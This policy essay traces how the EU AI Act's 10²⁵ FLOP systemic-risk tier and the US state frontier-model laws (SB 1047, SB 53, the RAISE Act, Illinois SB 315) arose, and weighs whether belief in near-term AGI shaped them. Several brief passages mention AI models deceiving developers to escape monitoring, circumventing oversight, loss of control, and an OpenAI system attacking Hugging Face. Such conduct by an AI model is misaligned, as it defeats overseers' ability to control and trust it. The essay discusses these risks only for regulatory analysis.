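The EU's AI Act places duties on companies that build general-purpose AI models, and the heaviest duties apply to those whose models are trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The first draft of the Act had no such rules; EU governments and members of the European Parliament added them between 2021 and 2023. Drafts from most stages of the negotiations are public, so readers can trace when each idea was introduced and which reasons officials gave for it.

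### Drafts before ChatGPT

The European Commission, which proposes EU laws, adopted its draft of the Act on 21 April 2021. The draft regulated AI according to its use. Software for ranking job applicants, for example, would count as high-risk, and the company selling it would have to meet requirements on data, documentation and human oversight. The draft had no rules for general-purpose models, which have no single use.

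The member states' governments, which negotiate in the Council of the EU, tried to fill this gap within months. The Council's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), a progress report by the Slovenian presidency that November, describes the problem as one of responsibility, because a company might build general-purpose AI into a high-risk product and the original developer might have little or no influence over whether that product obeyed the law. Slovenia proposed exempting the developer. Under its text, which Open Future's *Slovenian presidency proposal to exclude GPAI from scope* (2021) quotes, selling a general-purpose system would not "as such" trigger any duty, and the duties would fall on whoever gave the system a particular purpose.

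After taking over the presidency, France reversed this in May 2022. The Council of the EU's *Proposition de Règlement du Parlement européen et du Conseil* (2022) placed duties on developers whose general-purpose systems others might use for high-risk purposes. They would have to manage risks, meet standards for data and accuracy, and keep technical documents for ten years. The French presidency wanted "a fair sharing of responsibilities along the AI value chain". Its examples of general-purpose functions included speech recognition and translation. The text exempted small and medium-sized companies, and any developer that in good faith ruled out high-risk uses in its instructions. The second exemption makes sense if the danger is a customer using a translation system in a courtroom. It would be useless against a system that might escape human control, so the drafters were evidently not thinking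 about AGI.

The Czech presidency that followed wanted general-purpose AI in high-risk uses to meet every high-risk requirement, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2023). The governments instead agreed that only certain requirements would apply, and that the Commission would specify how in a later act, after a consultation and an impact assessment (Council of the EU press release, 2022).

ChatGPT cannot have caused any of this, because OpenAI released it on 30 November 2022, after EU governments had agreed on the text. The Czech presidency had sent out its final version by mid-November, according to Table.Media's *AI Act* (2022), and Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, EU Council adopts its position for future interinstitutional negotiations* dates the governments' agreement to 18 November. Ministers formally approved the text on 6 December.

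### The letter on "very powerful" AI

The best evidence that an expectation of rapid progress influenced the Act is an open letter that twelve members of the European Parliament published in April 2023. Agence Europe's *European Parliament co-rapporteurs call for a high-level global summit on artificial intelligence* dates it to the 17th. The signatories included Dragoş Tudorache and Brando Benifei, the co-rapporteurs who led Parliament's work on the Act. Most of the others were leading the work for their political groups.

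They wrote that technological progress was "faster and more unpredictable than policy-makers around the world have anticipated", and described the past year's improvements in generative AI as exponential. They therefore thought an Act organised around particular uses was not enough, and promised to add rules specifically for foundation models. They also called for a world summit on very powerful AI and asked companies to keep control over how their systems developed.

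Two months later, on 14 June, Parliament adopted its position, which included a new Article 28b. According to Taylor Wessing, the article brought the term "foundation model" into the legal text for the first time and placed duties on all such models, whatever their risk category. The people who made the promise had the power to keep it and had given their reason beforehand. Few other measures have such a clear record linking a belief about the pace of AI to a change in the text.

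The letter does not express a belief in near-term AGI, however. Its signatories mostly described past progress, gave no dates and did not mention AGI. They were replying to the open letter of March 2023 in which the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4 and warned about losing control of civilisation. They agreed that AI needed political attention but disagreed with some of the institute's "more alarmist statements". They had therefore considered an argument about superhuman AI and not fully endorsed it.

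Some signatories may have been more worried than the letter suggests, since they came from five political groups, from the Greens to the nationalist right, and had to agree on every sentence. Their warning that inaction could lead to "more challenging future scenarios" is vague enough to include loss of control. But the letter can be explained by ChatGPT alone, which they could see millions of people using. They cited "widespread public access to powerful AI" as one of the two developments that had made them reconsider their work. *EU lawmakers call for summit to control 'very powerful' AI* (2023), a Reuters report published by Inquirer, used ChatGPT as its example of such systems.

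### How the threshold reached 10²⁵

Parliament, the Council and the Commission then negotiated a common text. Spain, which now held the Council presidency, set out a possible compromise in the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), a note of 17 October. It suggested extra duties for "very capable" foundation models, identified by a FLOP threshold, and separate duties for general-purpose systems with at least 10,000 business users or 45 million other users. The EU's Digital Services Act already used 45 million users to identify the largest online platforms, which must assess and reduce "systemic risks".

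Companies began lobbying over the plan immediately. Hub France IA (2023), a French industry association, published a joint statement on it with firms including the German start-up Nyonic. At the next round of talks, on 24 October, negotiators seemed close to agreeing on a tiered system. Taylor Wessing's *AI Act at risk* (2023) explains that Parliament dropped its plan to treat all foundation models alike and the strictest duties would mainly affect leading developers, most of them outside Europe.

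In November France, Germany and Italy tried to remove the legal duties on foundation models. Their joint paper, reported in Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023), proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" instead of untested rules. TechInformed quotes their central argument, that the risks lie "in the application of AI systems rather than in the technology itself". France and Germany also had young developers to protect, Mistral and Aleph Alpha, which had pressed for lighter rules. Talks on 27 November ended without progress on the issue, according to Agence Europe's *European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock on foundation models*.

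The next day Spain offered a weaker version with what it called "only very limited obligations". This second Council of the EU note set the threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP, the figure in the executive order Biden had signed a month earlier. It would also have covered any model with 10,000 registered business users in the EU.

By 6 December negotiators had a new draft, the *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* (2023). It lowered the threshold to 10²⁵ and dropped the rule that automatically covered models based on their business users. Spain had proposed requiring every developer to evaluate its models, but the new draft required this only above the threshold, where it also added a duty of adversarial testing. The three institutions reached a political agreement on 8 December. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* traces much of the agreement's substance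 to Parliament, its structure to the Council, and other elements to the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act.

Two of these last-minute changes help show whether officials were acting on a belief in near-term AGI. One lowered the threshold for training computation. GPT-4's estimated training computation was a fifth of the old threshold but twice the new one, so the rules would now cover the best model already on sale, as well as whatever came next. This makes the rules look more like a response to capabilities that models had already shown than a preparation for AGI. But an official who expected AGI soon might also have preferred the lower threshold, to have the duties working early, and the drafts contain no explanation of the change.

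The negotiators dropped a test that would have automatically classified models by their number of business users, which suggests that they cared more about capability than popularity. A compute threshold can cover a model before anyone outside the laboratory has used it, while a user threshold would have included a mediocre chatbot that thousands of companies had bought. If the negotiators had only been reacting to ChatGPT's popularity, counting users would have been the obvious method, and the Digital Services Act offered a precedent. They did keep the number of business users as a factor the Commission considers when deciding whether a model below the compute threshold poses a systemic risk.

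### A model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Under the Act, a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. These are difficult to measure directly, so the Act presumes that a model has them if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP.

By the usual rule of thumb, training a language model with 250 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens of text takes 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, three times the threshold. A company planning such a model must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or of learning that it will. If it settles its plans on 1 March, the notice is due by 15 March, even if training starts in the summer. The threshold applies to cumulative training compute, so a company that stopped at 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP would pass it by adding another 3 × 10²⁴ later.

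The table compares this model with one trained using a tenth of the computation. The smaller model still counts as general-purpose because the cut-off for a model that can generate language is 10²³ FLOP, according to the guidelines summarised in the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*.

| Duty | Model trained with 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | Model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
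|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for regulators | Yes | Yes |
| Give information to companies that build on the model | Yes | Yes |
| Have a policy for obeying EU copyright law | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the training content | Yes | Yes |
| Evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing | No | Yes |
| Assess and reduce systemic risks | No | Yes |
| Track and report serious incidents | No | Yes |
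| Secure the model and its physical infrastructure | No | Yes |

A developer that releases the smaller model under a free and open-source licence is exempt from the first two duties, but the exemption does not apply to the larger model.

The company can contest the presumption. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) explains that the company must show from the model's capabilities that the model does not pose a systemic risk. It might show, for instance, that poor training data left the model far behind the leading ones. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing a systemic risk, on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of scientists.

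The company needs no licence to train its model, and the Act sets no capability level at which training must stop. The added duties are also fairly cheap compared with a training run this large, so a legislator who thinks AGI very unlikely could still support them as a hedge.

### Loss of control in the preamble

The Act comes closest to expressing concern about AGI in a recital, a part of the preamble that explains the law but imposes no duties. Among many other dangers, the recital lists problems of control "relating to alignment with human intent" and the risk of models copying themselves or training other models. Both were already in the December draft.

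The drafters took much of this from elsewhere. They introduced the list as something "international approaches" had identified, and its wording on self-replication matches the G7's voluntary code of conduct for AI developers, which Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs has published. National Law Review's *G7 Leaders Agree on Guiding Principles and Code of Conduct* (2023) dates the code to 30 October 2023. The EU takes part in the G7 and had accepted the code's wording just over five weeks before it appeared in the draft.

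France, Germany and Italy are all G7 members, and Agence Europe's *France, Germany and Italy unite to oppose rules on foundation models* reports that they wanted self-regulation that followed the G7's principles. These three governments denied that the technology itself was the source of risk, but still accepted an international code that mentions self-replicating models. A government gives up almost nothing by agreeing to that wording, so its agreement is weak evidence of what anyone expected.

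The recital shows that the negotiators knew about the risk of losing control of AI and thought it worth naming, as they would if they were only hedging against it. It also lists bias, disinformation and threats to privacy, and nothing in the list suggests that the negotiators thought loss of control was near or more likely than the other risks.

### A threshold meant to move

*Article 51* of the Act also requires the European Commission to amend the threshold when necessary "to reflect the state of the art", taking account of developments such as better algorithms and more efficient hardware. The December draft had only allowed it to do so. The legislators therefore expected AI to change enough to make a fixed threshold outdated.

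That expectation is much weaker than a belief in AGI. Many governments adjust their income-tax bands every year because they expect prices to rise, which doesn't imply that they expect hyperinflation. The Commission's 2021 proposal would already have let it update the lists of AI techniques the Act covered and of high-risk uses. When legislators made the compute threshold updatable too, they were following their usual practice with technology.

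A fixed threshold becomes outdated as training computation grows and algorithms improve. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train and was released in March 2023. If the computation used to train leading models grows fourfold a year, a model with the same lead three years later would take about 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. The threshold of 10²⁵ would then cover developers up to three and a half years behind the leader, so the Commission would have to raise it to limit the duties to the most advanced models. However, better algorithms let a company reach a given capability with less computation, which is a reason to lower the threshold. The consolidated text of July 2026 still sets it at 10²⁵.

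The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a set of questions and answers, explains that the Act is meant to cover the most advanced models at a given time, and that these may change with the state of the art and as society adapts to more capable AI. A model could therefore leave the strictest category without becoming less capable, because newer models had overtaken it. This is reasonable for risks such as fraud, which banks and the police learn to handle. Officials who were mainly worried about AGI would have had more reason to set a fixed level of capability, since a system that can escape human control remains dangerous after a better one appears.

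### The Code of Practice and the power to enforce

The Act's duties are broad, and companies can follow a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply. The Code, published in July 2025, gives loss of control more weight than the Act does. Its safety and security chapter, which concerns only models with systemic risk, names four risks that companies must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers; cyber-attacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The Code also calls for each company to estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the next risk level it has defined, and to justify the estimate.

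A company that follows the Code therefore has to forecast its own progress, which the Act never explicitly requires. But independent experts drafted the Code in 2024 and 2025, with comments from companies, governments and campaigners, so it can't show what legislators believed in December 2023. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, said in May 2025 that she expected AI to approach human reasoning the following year, but that remark also came too late to show what legislators had believed. At most, the Code and the remark suggest that people in and around the Commission were taking very advanced AI more seriously by 2025.

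The duties on general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, a year after the Act entered into force, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*. The Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate models itself, order a company to reduce a risk, and restrict or withdraw a model from the European market. It can also fine the developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

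The schedule counts only slightly against a belief in near-term AGI. The law delayed these powers until August 2026, almost 32 months after the political agreement, and an official who expected AGI by 2027 would probably have wanted them sooner. But EU laws usually have long transition periods, and this one originally gave developers of general-purpose models a year less than it gave most sellers of high-risk systems.

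The powers are ordinary, since European authorities can already withdraw unsafe toys and machines from sale. Withdrawing a model from the European market would not stop its developer from running it in California, so this power is of limited use against a system that might escape control.

### The transparency duties

The four duties on all general-purpose models would very probably exist even if no European official had thought about AGI. Two of them, to keep technical documentation and to give information to companies that build on a model, follow from the problem of responsibility that Slovenia and France had worked on before ChatGPT. For example, a small company that builds a recruitment tool on someone else's model cannot describe the tool's limits to a regulator unless the model's developer tells it what they are.

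In November 2023, the Spanish presidency was still describing both the Council's and Parliament's rules as attempts to share responsibilities more fairly among companies. This is not a complete account of Parliament's motives, because the presidency had reason to stress common ground while trying to get governments to accept a compromise. The letter of April 2023 contained nothing about fairness between companies. However, the fairness explanation fits both the content and the history of these two duties.

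The other two duties came from a dispute over copyright. Artists, publishers and other rights holders wanted to know whether developers had trained models on their work, and EU law already let them refuse permission for commercial data mining. Under the December draft, developers had to respect such refusals wherever they trained their models, so that nobody could gain an advantage in Europe by training under weaker copyright rules abroad. ChatGPT and image generators made the issue urgent in 2023, but it has nothing to do with AGI.

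### The systemic-risk duties

The duties above the threshold are harder to explain unless lawmakers expected AI to keep improving. Fairness to downstream companies does not require developers to test for dangerous capabilities, and drafts from before ChatGPT contained nothing like these duties. They appeared only after the April letter, whose signatories wanted special rules because AI was improving faster than they had expected.

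However, existing models and ordinary politics explain much of it. By the time of the agreement, GPT-4 had been on sale for nine months. The EU already imposed systemic-risk duties on the largest online platforms, so a similar tier for the largest AI models was a natural step. The tier also suited European industry. No European company was then known to have trained a model above 10²⁵ FLOP, so at first the tier would spare Mistral and Aleph Alpha and apply to their American competitors. This helps explain why France and Germany accepted the deal after trying to avoid legal duties, but not where the idea of the tier came from.

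Some of the lobbying came from people worried about advanced AI. RCG, an organisation that works to reduce the risks of such AI, used its position paper *AI Act Trilogue* to ask for a compute threshold to identify frontier models, and offered paragraphs that legislators could put straight into the Act. Lobbying by such groups may be part of why legislators chose to measure computation, when they might otherwise have counted users. But legislators could adopt a compute threshold without sharing any forecast of AGI, because such a threshold, like the one in Biden's order, assumes only that more computation tends to produce more capable models.

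If officials had not expected rapid progress, the Act would probably still have required some testing of the most capable models, since GPT-4 already existed and worried people. But it would have been less likely to measure computation, require notice before a model was finished, or oblige the Commission to keep revising the threshold, so those features can reasonably be attributed to a belief that AI would keep improving quickly. No draft or statement from the negotiations links any of them to a belief that AGI was near, and the disagreement of the three largest member states makes it unlikely that such a belief was common among the governments that approved the Act.

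## State laws on frontier models in the United States

Congress has not imposed duties like the EU's on companies that build the most capable models, so the binding American rules for them come from the states. California's legislature passed the first bill, SB 1047, in August 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. He signed a milder one, SB 53, a year later. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and Illinois's governor signed SB 315 in July 2026. Legislators often open state bills with findings on why they think a law is necessary, so it is fairly easy to check whether they cited AGI.

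### What the bills require

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have required developers to have a written safety protocol and the ability to shut a model down completely before they began training it. They would also have had to take reasonable care to prevent mass casualties and similarly grave harms, and could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing such harms. The state's attorney general could have sued for damages.

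SB 53 mostly requires disclosure. The enacted text, archived as AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires the largest developers to publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, and to summarise their risk assessments when they release a model. It sets no level of risk at which a company must hold a model back, so a company whose framework tolerates a lot of risk could release a dangerous model without breaking the law, as long as it reported honestly.

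New York and Illinois modeled their laws on SB 53, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains. The amended RAISE Act (New York State Legislature, *S. 8828*) and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* both repeat most of SB 53's definitions word for word. Illinois added annual independent audits, which no other state had required, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

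| | SB 1047 (California) | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act as amended (New York) | SB 315 (Illinois) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Vetoed 29 September 2024 | Signed 29 September 2025 | Signed 19 December 2025; amendments signed 27 March 2026 | Signed 6 July 2026 |
| Takes effect | Never | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; audits from 2028 |
| Models covered | Trained with over 10²⁶ operations costing over $100 million, and some fine-tuned versions | Trained with over 10²⁶ operations | As SB 53 | As SB 53 |
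| Who has the main duties | Any developer of a covered model | Developers with annual revenue above $500 million | As SB 53 | As SB 53 |
| Harms covered | Mass casualties from weapons of mass destruction; mass casualties or $500 million in damage from cyber-attacks on infrastructure or crimes by a barely supervised model; comparable harms | Over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident in which a model helps with such weapons, commits certain crimes or cyber-attacks unsupervised, or evades control | As SB 53 | As SB 53 |
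| Main duties | Reasonable care, shutdown ability, no release at unreasonable risk, annual audits | Publish and follow a safety framework, summarise risk assessments, protect whistleblowers | Publish and follow a framework, summarise risk assessments, file a disclosure statement with the state | As SB 53, plus a disclosure statement and annual audits |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
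| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of training computation, then 30%, plus damages | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

Under SB 1047, a developer that spent $200 million on the computation to train a model could have faced a fine of up to $20 million for a first violation that injured someone, damaged property or posed an imminent threat to public safety, and up to $60 million for a second, in addition to any damages. SB 53 limits the fine to $1 million per violation, regardless of the size of the model or the harm.

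New York's penalties shrank in a similar way. The bill introduced in March 2025, the New York State Legislature's *A. 6453*, would have allowed fines of up to 5 per cent of the same cost for a first violation and 15 per cent for later ones, or $10 million and $30 million for this developer. The version that the legislature passed that June made those two amounts the fixed limits, according to Willkie Farr & Gallagher (2025). The amended law lowers them to $1 million and $3 million.

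### What the texts assume about future models

Legislators could have supported these bills for at least three reasons. They might have expected AGI soon. They might have thought that the next few models could help someone cause mass casualties, or that models already on sale were powerful enough that companies should disclose how they handled the risks. Only the first reason depends on when AGI will arrive, because a model could become very good at helping people make pathogens decades before any model could do most human work.

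SB 1047 relied mainly on a forecast about the next models. According to its findings, "future development in artificial intelligence" could create new threats, including chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. When the legislature passed the bill, no developer was publicly known to have trained a model above the 10²⁶ threshold. The drafters were writing for the next generation of models, as Biden's officials had been when they chose the same figure for the 2023 executive order, and neither group had to expect AGI to do so.

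Legislative staff described the problem behind SB 1047 in different ways. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) begins with recent advances in processing power and the rise of big data. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) opens with a letter in which current and former employees of AI companies warn that losing control of autonomous AI could result in human extinction. Assembly members who read their briefing therefore saw the most alarming argument for the bill. However, quoting the warning doesn't show that staff believed it, and the quoted passage gives no date for AGI.

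SB 53's findings focus more on why companies should disclose how they handle the risks of present models. They state that major developers already publish safety frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of them report enough, or consistently enough, to protect the public. The findings also mention recent "advances in AI model capabilities". They are more tentative about future risks, stating that "there is concern" that advanced AI could pose catastrophic risks, including hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. New York's amended act repeats this sentence without the list of dangers. The Illinois text has no findings.

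One finding in SB 53 is evidence that legislators did not expect AGI soon. The legislature found that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, might become dangerous in the future, and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time". This suggests that legislators expected dangerous capabilities to spread slowly enough for them to pass another law. Someone who expected AGI in three years would have been less confident that there would be time.

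The provisions on internal use are the best evidence that somebody involved in SB 53 was thinking about much more advanced AI. Large developers must assess the dangers of using a model inside the company, including the danger that it will get around human oversight, and send the state summaries every three months or on another reasonable schedule they set. Legislators who wanted only to protect customers would have had little reason to cover models that customers cannot use. People who expect AGI soon often worry that companies will use their most capable unreleased systems to build better ones.

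Similarly, a company must report a model that deceives it to escape monitoring if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe, even when nobody is hurt. The law excludes deception in tests designed to provoke it, so the drafters evidently knew about such tests. However, these provisions are useful even without AGI. The OpenAI system that attacked Hugging Face, for example, was far from able to do most human work.

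SB 53's revenue threshold doesn't fit well with a belief in near-term AGI. Only developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue have to publish a safety framework, and only they face civil penalties for breaking the law. A well-funded laboratory could train the world's most capable model before it sold anything, and its main duties would be to publish basic details about the model and report serious incidents. Legislators who were mainly worried about AGI would probably have covered such a laboratory fully. The legislature may have accepted this gap to avoid burdening start-ups, which is a stated aim of the law.

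### What the sponsors said about waiting

State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both California bills, presented SB 1047 as a modest step. ASIS International's *California's Legislature Passes Major AI Regulation to Implement Safety, Security Measures* quotes him as calling it a "commonsense measure" to codify commitments that large AI companies had already made. When he introduced the bill in February 2024, he said it was a chance to apply the lessons of a decade of unchecked growth in new technology. Neither argument depends on AGI being near. Wiener may have privately expected AGI soon, and he had reason not to say so, because critics were already dismissing the bill as a response to science fiction.

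When New York's RAISE Act was signed, Assemblymember Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes described a growing consensus among experts that the "policy window to address severe risks may close soon" (New York State Senate, *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*, 2025). Bores said the state was "seizing this narrow window" to gain the benefits of AI while managing its risks.

Neither of them explained why it would become too late to act. AI might soon become too dangerous for a law passed later to help, companies might become too powerful to regulate, or Congress might stop states from acting. Only the first possibility concerns the pace of AI, and AI could become that dangerous without being AGI.

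Their examples mostly concerned the next generation of models. They repeatedly cited the International AI Safety Report's warning that "near-future AI systems" might enable biological attacks or lead to society losing control of AI. In the New York State Senate's *Sen. Gounardes’ AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate*, published after the June 2025 vote, they also cited OpenAI's finding that its latest model could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat and was "on the cusp" of being able to help novices. The forecast about novices looks ahead a year or two at most, but it concerns only one dangerous skill.

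Illinois offers less evidence of what officials believed about timing. When Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, he said that Congress and the president should be passing similar laws but were unwilling because many of them were "captive to special interests", according to the Daily Herald. He explained why a state had to act but did not say how soon AI would become dangerous. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) classifies the bill's sponsorship as broadly bipartisan. It is unlikely that so many legislators from both parties shared a forecast of AGI, and they did not need one to support published safety plans and audits.

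### Newsom's veto and the expert report

Newsom's main objection to SB 1047 was that it regulated models by their size and cost instead of the risks of using them. According to Longterm Wiki's *SB 1047*, he argued that the bill would exempt small models used in dangerous settings and impose heavy duties on large models doing harmless work. He also preferred federal regulation.

In his veto message, Newsom agreed with Wiener that California should not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, but he asked for rules based on evidence of what AI systems could do. A governor who expected AGI within two or three years might have signed a flawed bill to avoid losing another year. The veto is therefore evidence that Newsom did not expect AGI that soon, but only modest evidence, because the technology industry is an important part of California's economy and had lobbied hard against the bill.

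On the day of the veto, Newsom announced that he would work with a group of experts, including the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, on better rules. In its final report, published in June 2025, the group argued that governments do not always need to observe a harm before acting to prevent it, since people can know that a nuclear weapon would do enormous damage without seeing one explode. The group was uncertain whether people who warn of the most extreme risks from AI were right, but argued that if they were, doing nothing would be extremely harmful. Bores and Gounardes quoted the report's warning that the chance to set up effective rules "may not remain open indefinitely".

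This argument for a hedge does not require extreme harm to be likely. Suppose that complying with a disclosure law costs developers a total of $50 million a year. If the law is meant to prevent an incident that would cause $1 billion in damage, SB 53's threshold for catastrophic harm, it would have to lower the yearly chance of that incident by five percentage points to justify its cost. If the incident would cause $100 billion in damage, a reduction of 0.05 percentage points would be enough.

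Li's involvement makes the report stronger evidence that people could support early action without expecting AGI. She had publicly opposed SB 1047, arguing that it would harm research and smaller developers, yet she helped lead a group that recommended more transparency from frontier companies. The legislature cited the group's principles with approval in SB 53 and praised whistleblower protection and incident reporting in the bill's findings. It may have cited the report partly because Newsom had commissioned it and would find it hard to reject.

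### Thin evidence and small models

Critics of SB 1047 argued that it would regulate harms nobody had seen. As of 2024, no AI model had caused anything close to mass casualties, and the bill would have exposed developers to large penalties based on forecasts. The lack of observed harm is a good reason not to ban a whole class of models, but it is a much weaker objection to requiring incident reports and published risk assessments, which would help supply the missing evidence.

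Disclosure does not guarantee good evidence, however. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that California will have to rely on media reports, whistleblowers' tips and the attorney general's suspicions to enforce its law. The Illinois audits partly address this problem, because an outsider will have access to the company's unredacted safety documents and will check whether it followed its own framework. The Illinois law still does not specify how safe a model must be.

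Newsom's objection about small models was sound. SB 1047 covered newly trained models only if the computation cost more than $100 million. If a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, training a model with 10²⁶ operations takes about 69 million chip-hours, which would cost $139 million at $2 an hour. If the price halved, the bill would no longer have covered the same model, though the model would be no less dangerous. A state agency could have changed the computing threshold starting in 2027, but the bill gave it no power to lower the cost requirement.

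The later laws drop the cost requirement, but none of the four state texts copied the lower threshold that Biden's order set for biological models. A biological model trained with 10²⁴ operations would have fallen under the federal reporting duty, but none of the state laws covers it. The omission is odd because legislators repeatedly cited biological weapons.

Practical considerations explain the states' choice of a size threshold at least as well as worry about AGI does. Such a threshold arguably suits people worried about AGI better than people worried about pathogens, because the first AGI is likely to come from one of the largest training runs. But the figure of 10²⁶ was already familiar from the federal order, companies can estimate their computation before training, and a high threshold spares universities and most start-ups. Each year, starting by January 2027, California's Department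 of Technology must recommend any changes to the definitions.

### Whether the states would have acted anyway

Federal inaction explains why the states wrote these laws better than it explains their contents. Biden's reporting requirement was still in force when California's legislature passed SB 1047, so Trump's later decision to revoke it cannot have caused that bill. After SB 1047 was vetoed in 2024, Wiener complained that companies building extremely powerful technology faced no binding restrictions from American policymakers. By the time California passed SB 53, Trump had revoked the reporting requirement and Congress had not replaced it. A strong federal law would probably have removed most of the demand for state laws.

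Legislators also had a reason to act quickly because the federal government might block state laws. New York's Senate passed the RAISE Act almost unanimously on 12 June 2025, while Congress was considering whether to stop states from regulating AI, according to IAPP's *NY sends AI frontier model bill to the governor's desk*. Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed it soon after Trump issued an order aimed at limiting such regulation. This reason to hurry applies whatever legislators expect from AI, since a state may find it easier to defend an existing law than to pass a new one under threat.

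Both states also regulate technology often. California's legislature sent Newsom 38 AI bills in 2024, including bills on deepfakes and election tampering, according to Pillsbury (2024). Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025) counts more than a dozen AI laws enacted there in 2025. In New York, the RAISE Act is near laws on addictive social media and AI companions in the New York State Senate's *General Business Law*. Given this record, both states would very probably have passed AI laws of some kind without any mention of AGI.

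Regret over social media could have made legislators less willing to wait for proof of harm, and Wiener's remarks in February 2024 suggest that it influenced him. But this regret does not explain why legislators concentrated on nuclear weapons and models that evade control. The obvious lesson of social media would be to protect children from chatbots, which New York did separately by requiring companion chatbots to have procedures for users who talk about harming themselves (MultiState's *AI Policy Overview New York*).

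The focus on catastrophe came more from researchers and campaign groups. The political arm of the Center for AI Safety, which had organised the 2023 statement on the risk of extinction, was among the sponsors of SB 1047. The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) lists three sponsoring groups: Encode, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action. If campaigners who believed very advanced AI was near helped to write the bills, their belief may have influenced the laws even if legislators did not share it. But these groups also had reasons unrelated to AGI to worry about the next models, so their involvement does not prove that belief in near-term AGI influenced the laws.

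AI companies' opposition explains why the laws were weakened, but not why the states wanted them. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, while Anthropic concluded after amendments that its benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Anthropic later endorsed SB 53. A disclosure law adds little work for a company that already publishes a safety framework, and it applies to competitors that do not. In New York, Bores and Gounardes said that technology lobbyists and venture capitalists had spent millions trying to defeat or weaken their bill.

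The three signed laws are not independent evidence of what officials believe. In the New York State Senate's *Sen. Gounardes and AM Bores*, the sponsors of the RAISE Act used California's new law to argue that such safeguards were possible, and Illinois then copied both states. Once companies have accepted a law in one state, another state can adopt it with much less thought about what AI will do.

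California would probably have required some disclosure from leading AI companies by about 2027 even if nobody had believed in near-term AGI. It would have been less likely to pass SB 53, a law centred on mass casualties and loss of control, in 2025 if campaigners and researchers had not warned about the next models. Their beliefs about AI's near future probably affected both the timing and the content of the law. There is no good evidence that the legislators who voted for the bill, or the governor who signed it, expected AGI within ten years.

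### From liability to disclosure

The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* called SB 53 the "weaker sequel" to SB 1047. California's legislature had already passed the stronger bill, but Newsom vetoed it. That supporters then accepted published frameworks and fines of $1 million does not necessarily mean they thought mass casualties were unlikely within a few years. The Assembly had approved SB 1047 by 48 votes to 16, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of its 80 members, or 54, so Wiener's supporters would have needed at least six more votes.

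New York's bill changed for similar reasons. As introduced, it would have required annual audits and banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk. Governor Hochul objected that the version legislators passed would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed it only after legislators agreed to bring it closer to California's law. Andrews, in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, attributes the changes to industry pressure that conflicted with the sponsors' wish for stronger safeguards.

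The sponsors' willingness to compromise is therefore little evidence of what they expected. A legislator might accept a weak law immediately because she thought AGI was three years away and a strong law could take longer than that to pass, or because she thought AGI was forty years away and wanted only disclosure. The governors' behaviour is better evidence, because both could have had stricter laws by signing the bills their legislatures had passed, and neither thought the danger pressing enough to accept the economic and political consequences.

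Illinois required the audits that California and New York had dropped, perhaps because its legislators had seen models such as Mythos, or perhaps because Pritzker was more willing than the other governors to impose them. It did not adopt SB 1047's duty of reasonable care or its ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk. A few months earlier, an Illinois senator had proposed a separate bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), which would have protected developers from liability for critical harms that they did not cause intentionally or recklessly, provided they published a safety protocol and a transparency report.

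The Illinois audits begin in January 2028, about eighteen months after Pritzker signed the law. Anyone who expected AGI by then would have wanted them sooner, although few firms in 2026 had the expertise to audit a frontier model, and the delay gives others time to acquire it.

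## US federal measures of 2026: tested capabilities and the superintelligence label

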